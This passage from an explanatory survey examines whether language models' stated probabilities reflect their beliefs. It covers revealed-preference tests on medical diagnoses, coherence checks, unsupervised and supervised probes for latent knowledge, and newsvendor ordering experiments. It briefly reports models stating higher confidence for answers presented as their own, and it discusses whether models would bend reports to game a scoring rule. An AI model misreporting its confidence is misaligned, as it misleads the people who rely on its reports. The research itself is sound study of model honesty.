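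A second estimate, of the mutual information between action and outcome, was above zero in all 16 combinations. It is probably less reliable, because its highest value, 0.42, was for Llama on the crying cases, where the table shows a gain of only 0.6%. For an ideal predictor, mutual information equals the reduction in log loss, so with three possible actions, 0.42 would mean a reduction of at least a quarter.

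A model can also fail the test because its reports are noisy. When Yamin and colleagues repeated the same question, the stated probabilities had an average standard deviation of about 0.10. Suppose a model believes one patient has a 30% chance of being ill and another has a 50% chance, but happens to state 40% for both. It will then favour treating the second patient, although its reports are accurate on average. Averaging several reports for each patient would reduce this problem.

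Passing the test doesn't show that a report is truthful either. A model that states random probabilities and acts at random passes, because its actions carry no information about the outcome. A further test detects some of these cases by checking whether "yes" becomes more common relative to "no" as the stated probability of illness rises. Only Llama clearly violated this pattern, and only on the diabetes cases. Violations were more common in choices that involved deferring, although GPT-5 with high reasoning effort had none.

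### The costs behind a model's choices

If the stated probabilities are close to the model's beliefs, its choices also show which errors it treats as worse. If p is the probability of illness, answering "no" has an expected loss of p × c₁, where c₁ is the loss from missing an illness. Answering "yes" has an expected loss of (1 − p) × c₂, where c₂ is the loss from a false alarm. The two are equal at p = c₂/(c₁ + c₂), so a model that switches from "no" to "yes" at 20% treats a missed illness as four times as bad as a false alarm.

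In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) estimated these costs, and the cost of deferring, for the same models and the same four kinds of diagnosis. They assumed that the probability of an action is proportional to exp(−expected cost), and found the costs that made the observed choices most likely. They also asked the models to state their own costs. The table shows how often the action with the lowest expected cost matched the model's actual choice.

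| Model | Costs the model stated | Costs fitted to its choices | Fitted, with its own stated probability in the prompt | Fitted, with the true probability in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal | 24.2% | 82.2% | 86.9% | 89.8% |
| GPT-5, high | 58.0% | 74.6% | 100.0% | 99.2% |
| Llama-4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% | 85.0% | 90.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% | 94.5% | 98.8% |

The models described their own priorities poorly, and usually exaggerated how much more weight they gave to a missed illness than to a false alarm. The comparison favours the fitted costs because the researchers chose them to match the models' choices. Some models deferred almost every time, which a very low cost of deferring is enough to explain. Even so, a stated cost ratio that predicts only 24% of three-way choices is of little use.

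The fourth column bears most directly on beliefs. Seeing their own stated probability in the prompt made the models defer less and choose more consistently. For GPT-5 with high reasoning effort, the fitted costs then explained every choice. An agent that already believed its stated probability and acted on it would have learned nothing from seeing it. So a probability that a model states in one conversation does not reliably predict its decision in another, but the model can base its decision on that probability if the developer puts it in the prompt.

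### Agreement among a model's own signals

A developer can also compare several measures of a model's confidence, such as a stated percentage, the token probability of an answer and how often the answer appears in repeated samples. These measures often disagree widely. In the comparison by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues described earlier, tuned models' stated percentages were much worse calibrated than their token probabilities, so the two can't both have been accurate measures of one belief.

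But the signals can disagree even when the report is accurate. As an earlier section showed, a reward for correct answers can make a model give its top answer at a rate far higher than its confidence that the answer is right. If that model reports its actual confidence, the sampling frequency is the misleading signal. Disagreement shows that at least one signal doesn't match the model's belief, but not which one.

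Repeating a question in a different setting gives clearer evidence, because a model's belief about an answer shouldn't depend on who gave it. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that models state higher percentages for an answer when it appears as their own, which is hard to explain if both numbers are sincere reports of the same belief.

The rules of probability provide another check. Suppose a model gives a 50% probability that a part is in stock, a 20% probability that the repair will take more than a week if it is, and a 90% probability if it isn't. Its overall probability that the repair will take more than a week should then be 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 55%. If it states 40%, the four probabilities can't all belong to one coherent set of beliefs.

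In their first study, Yamin and colleagues ran this check on the medical tasks. They asked each language model for the probability of illness with and without an extra detail about the patient, and for the probability of each possible value of that detail. The typical discrepancy was usually much larger than for a simple statistical model trained on the true probabilities. No language model was consistently more coherent than the others, and those that did well on the tests of choices did not necessarily do well on this check.

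Coherence is not a reliable sign that reported probabilities match beliefs. People's beliefs often violate the rules of probability, so a person who reports such beliefs accurately will fail a coherence test. A model that always gave its grader's probabilities instead of its own would pass every coherence test if those were coherent.

### Looking for beliefs inside the network

A probe might find a belief that the model's output doesn't express. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, introduced a way to train one without any correct answers. They turned each yes-or-no question into two texts, one answering "yes" and the other "no". A probe read the network's activity on each text and produced two probabilities of truth, p₊ and p₋. Training minimized

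(p₊ − (1 − p₋))² + min(p₊, p₋)².

The first term is zero if the two probabilities add up to one. The second term stops the probe from always giving 50%. Across six models and ten sets of questions, the probe was on average four percentage points more accurate than the models' own answers. It also stayed accurate when prompts led the models to give wrong answers, which suggests that they still contained information about the right ones.

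However, a probe can minimize the training loss without detecting truth. Take any property that a question either has or lacks, such as being about an animal. Let p₊ be 1 and p₋ be 0 for questions with the property, and the reverse for all others. Both terms of the loss are then zero, so a probe for animals does as well on the loss as a probe for truth. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) made this argument in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery*. They also found that when they added an irrelevant word or a fictional character's opinion to the texts, probes often detected the word or opinion instead of the correct answer. For the same reason, a probe could detect what a typical person would think, which is the human simulator problem from the last section.

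*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) avoids this ambiguity by training probes to recognize correct answers to factual questions in three open models. The probes ranked correct answers above incorrect ones more often than the models' output probabilities did, with an average relative gap of 40%. In some cases, a probe ranked the right answer first even though the model never produced it in 1,000 samples. This is good evidence that the models contain information their answers leave out. But Yamin and colleagues point out that the labels used to train such probes bring in outside information, so a probe's output may not reflect the model's own belief.

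To count as a belief, the information should also influence what the model does. Researchers can test this by changing the internal activity that seems to represent the belief and checking whether the model's actions change accordingly. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) combines such interventions with probes and behavioural tests. In the paper's task, a model infers a user's hidden preferences and recommends something suitable. A rational recommender would form uncertain beliefs about the preferences, use them to compute the expected value of each option, and then choose. The study tests each step separately because a model can learn to make the right recommendations without following these steps.

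### Changing only the stated loss

The most direct test would hold the belief fixed, change only the loss, and see whether the answer moves to the statistic the theory predicts. Experiments on a classic stock-ordering problem come close to this. A shop buys an item for 3 francs and sells it for 12, and unsold items are worthless. Ordering one item too few loses 9 francs of profit, and ordering one too many loses 3. This is pinball loss with a ratio of three to one, so the best order is the 75% quantile of demand. If the purchase price rises to 9 francs, the ratio reverses and the best order is the 25% quantile.

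In *Large Language Newsvendor*, Liu, Chen and Zhong (2025) gave this problem to GPT-4, GPT-4o and the small model LLaMA-8B. They told the models that demand was equally likely to be any number from 1 to 300, so the best orders were about 225 and 75. The next table gives the average orders as quantiles of the stated demand. The last three rows come from a version where demand was between 901 and 1,200 and the prompt included the formula for the best order.

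| Who ordered | Shortage three times as costly (best: 75%) | Excess three times as costly (best: 25%) |
|---|---|---|
| People, in an earlier experiment | 59% | 45% |
| GPT-4 | 61% | 58% |
| GPT-4o | 59% | 56% |
| LLaMA-8B | 49% | 53% |
| GPT-4, with the formula | 71% | 26% |
| GPT-4o, with the formula | 75% | 25% |
| LLaMA-8B, with the formula | 34% | 33% |

Reversing the costs should have lowered the order by 150 items. Without the formula, GPT-4 and GPT-4o lowered it by only 7, and LLaMA-8B raised it. People did better, lowering it by 43. The models stayed near the middle of the range whatever the loss, and sometimes they worked out the best order and then moved away from it, for example to reduce a perceived risk.

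Liu and colleagues attribute the bias to the models' architecture because it persisted when they supplied the formula. In their own results, though, GPT-4o ordered almost perfectly when given the formula, which suggests a different explanation for that model. It could compute the right quantile but didn't work out for itself that, given the costs, it should order a quantile.

The experiment doesn't hold the models' beliefs completely fixed, because each model placed 15 orders in a row and learned the actual demand after each one. After their largest errors, GPT-4 and GPT-4o moved their next order towards the latest demand in 83% to 100% of cases, compared with 17% to 38% for people. The models may not have fully accepted the stated distribution, and adjusting towards recent demand would also pull their average order towards the middle of that distribution.

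Other results on the same problem conflict. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) tested six models at the same prices, and none lowered its average order by more than 26 items when the costs reversed. But it asked the models to simulate human participants, so an order near the middle may have imitated them well. In *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy* (2025), by contrast, models' orders clustered near the best quantity by default.

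Newer models may still have some of this weakness. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu et al., 2026) tested Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5 Mini on 1,320 ordering problems where the models had to estimate demand themselves. The results suggest that models working alone respond less accurately to the costs of shortage and excess than standard formulas do. But having a formula calculate the orders from a model's estimates made little difference overall. Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.494 when it chose the orders itself and 0.501 when it only supplied the estimates, a difference within the margin of error. It scored highest, at 0.538, when it saw a formula's recommendation and could overrule it.

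Stated costs had a clearer effect on the medical decisions. When Yamin and colleagues put costs in the prompt, the costs implied by the models' choices usually moved towards the stated ones, though some moved only part of the way and others too far. For GPT-5, they moved in the wrong direction in 12.5% of settings with high reasoning effort and 25% with minimal effort.

Their earlier study also includes a small test in which the models were told that their probability of illness would be scored by squared error in some prompts and by absolute error in others. Squared error rewards an accurate probability, while absolute error, as the first section showed, rewards a report of 0% or 100%, whichever is closer to the belief. If a model's beliefs were spread evenly between 0 and 1, moving each to the nearer end would produce a root-mean-square change of 0.29 in the reports. The table shows the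 actual changes from the ordinary prompt, averaged over the four tasks.

| Model | Spread when repeating the ordinary prompt | Change when told squared error | Change when told absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal | 0.110 | 0.108 | 0.107 |
| GPT-5, high | 0.089 | 0.070 | 0.063 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.091 | 0.095 | 0.096 |
| Llama-4 Scout | 0.097 | 0.218 | 0.217 |

For every model, absolute error had about the same effect as squared error. Llama's reports changed a lot under both, so it was probably reacting to the extra text rather than to the particular loss. The models evidently didn't adjust their reports to get the best score. They may have ignored the loss, or they may have been honest because the prompts also asked for their "best probability estimate".

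No published experiment seems to give a model a skewed set of probabilities, change only the stated loss, and check whether the model's single numerical answer moves between the mode, the median and the mean. The ordering problem with evenly spread demand can't distinguish the median from the mean, because both are 150.5. The repair example would work well because its mode, median and mean are all different.

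Such an experiment would measure whether models can work out the best report for a loss described in a prompt, not how the training loss affects their answers. The training loss can shape a model's answers even if it is never described to the model. The evidence on training is stronger. In the star-rating experiments described earlier, fine-tuning on the squared error of the mean gave much more accurate means than fine-tuning on log loss.
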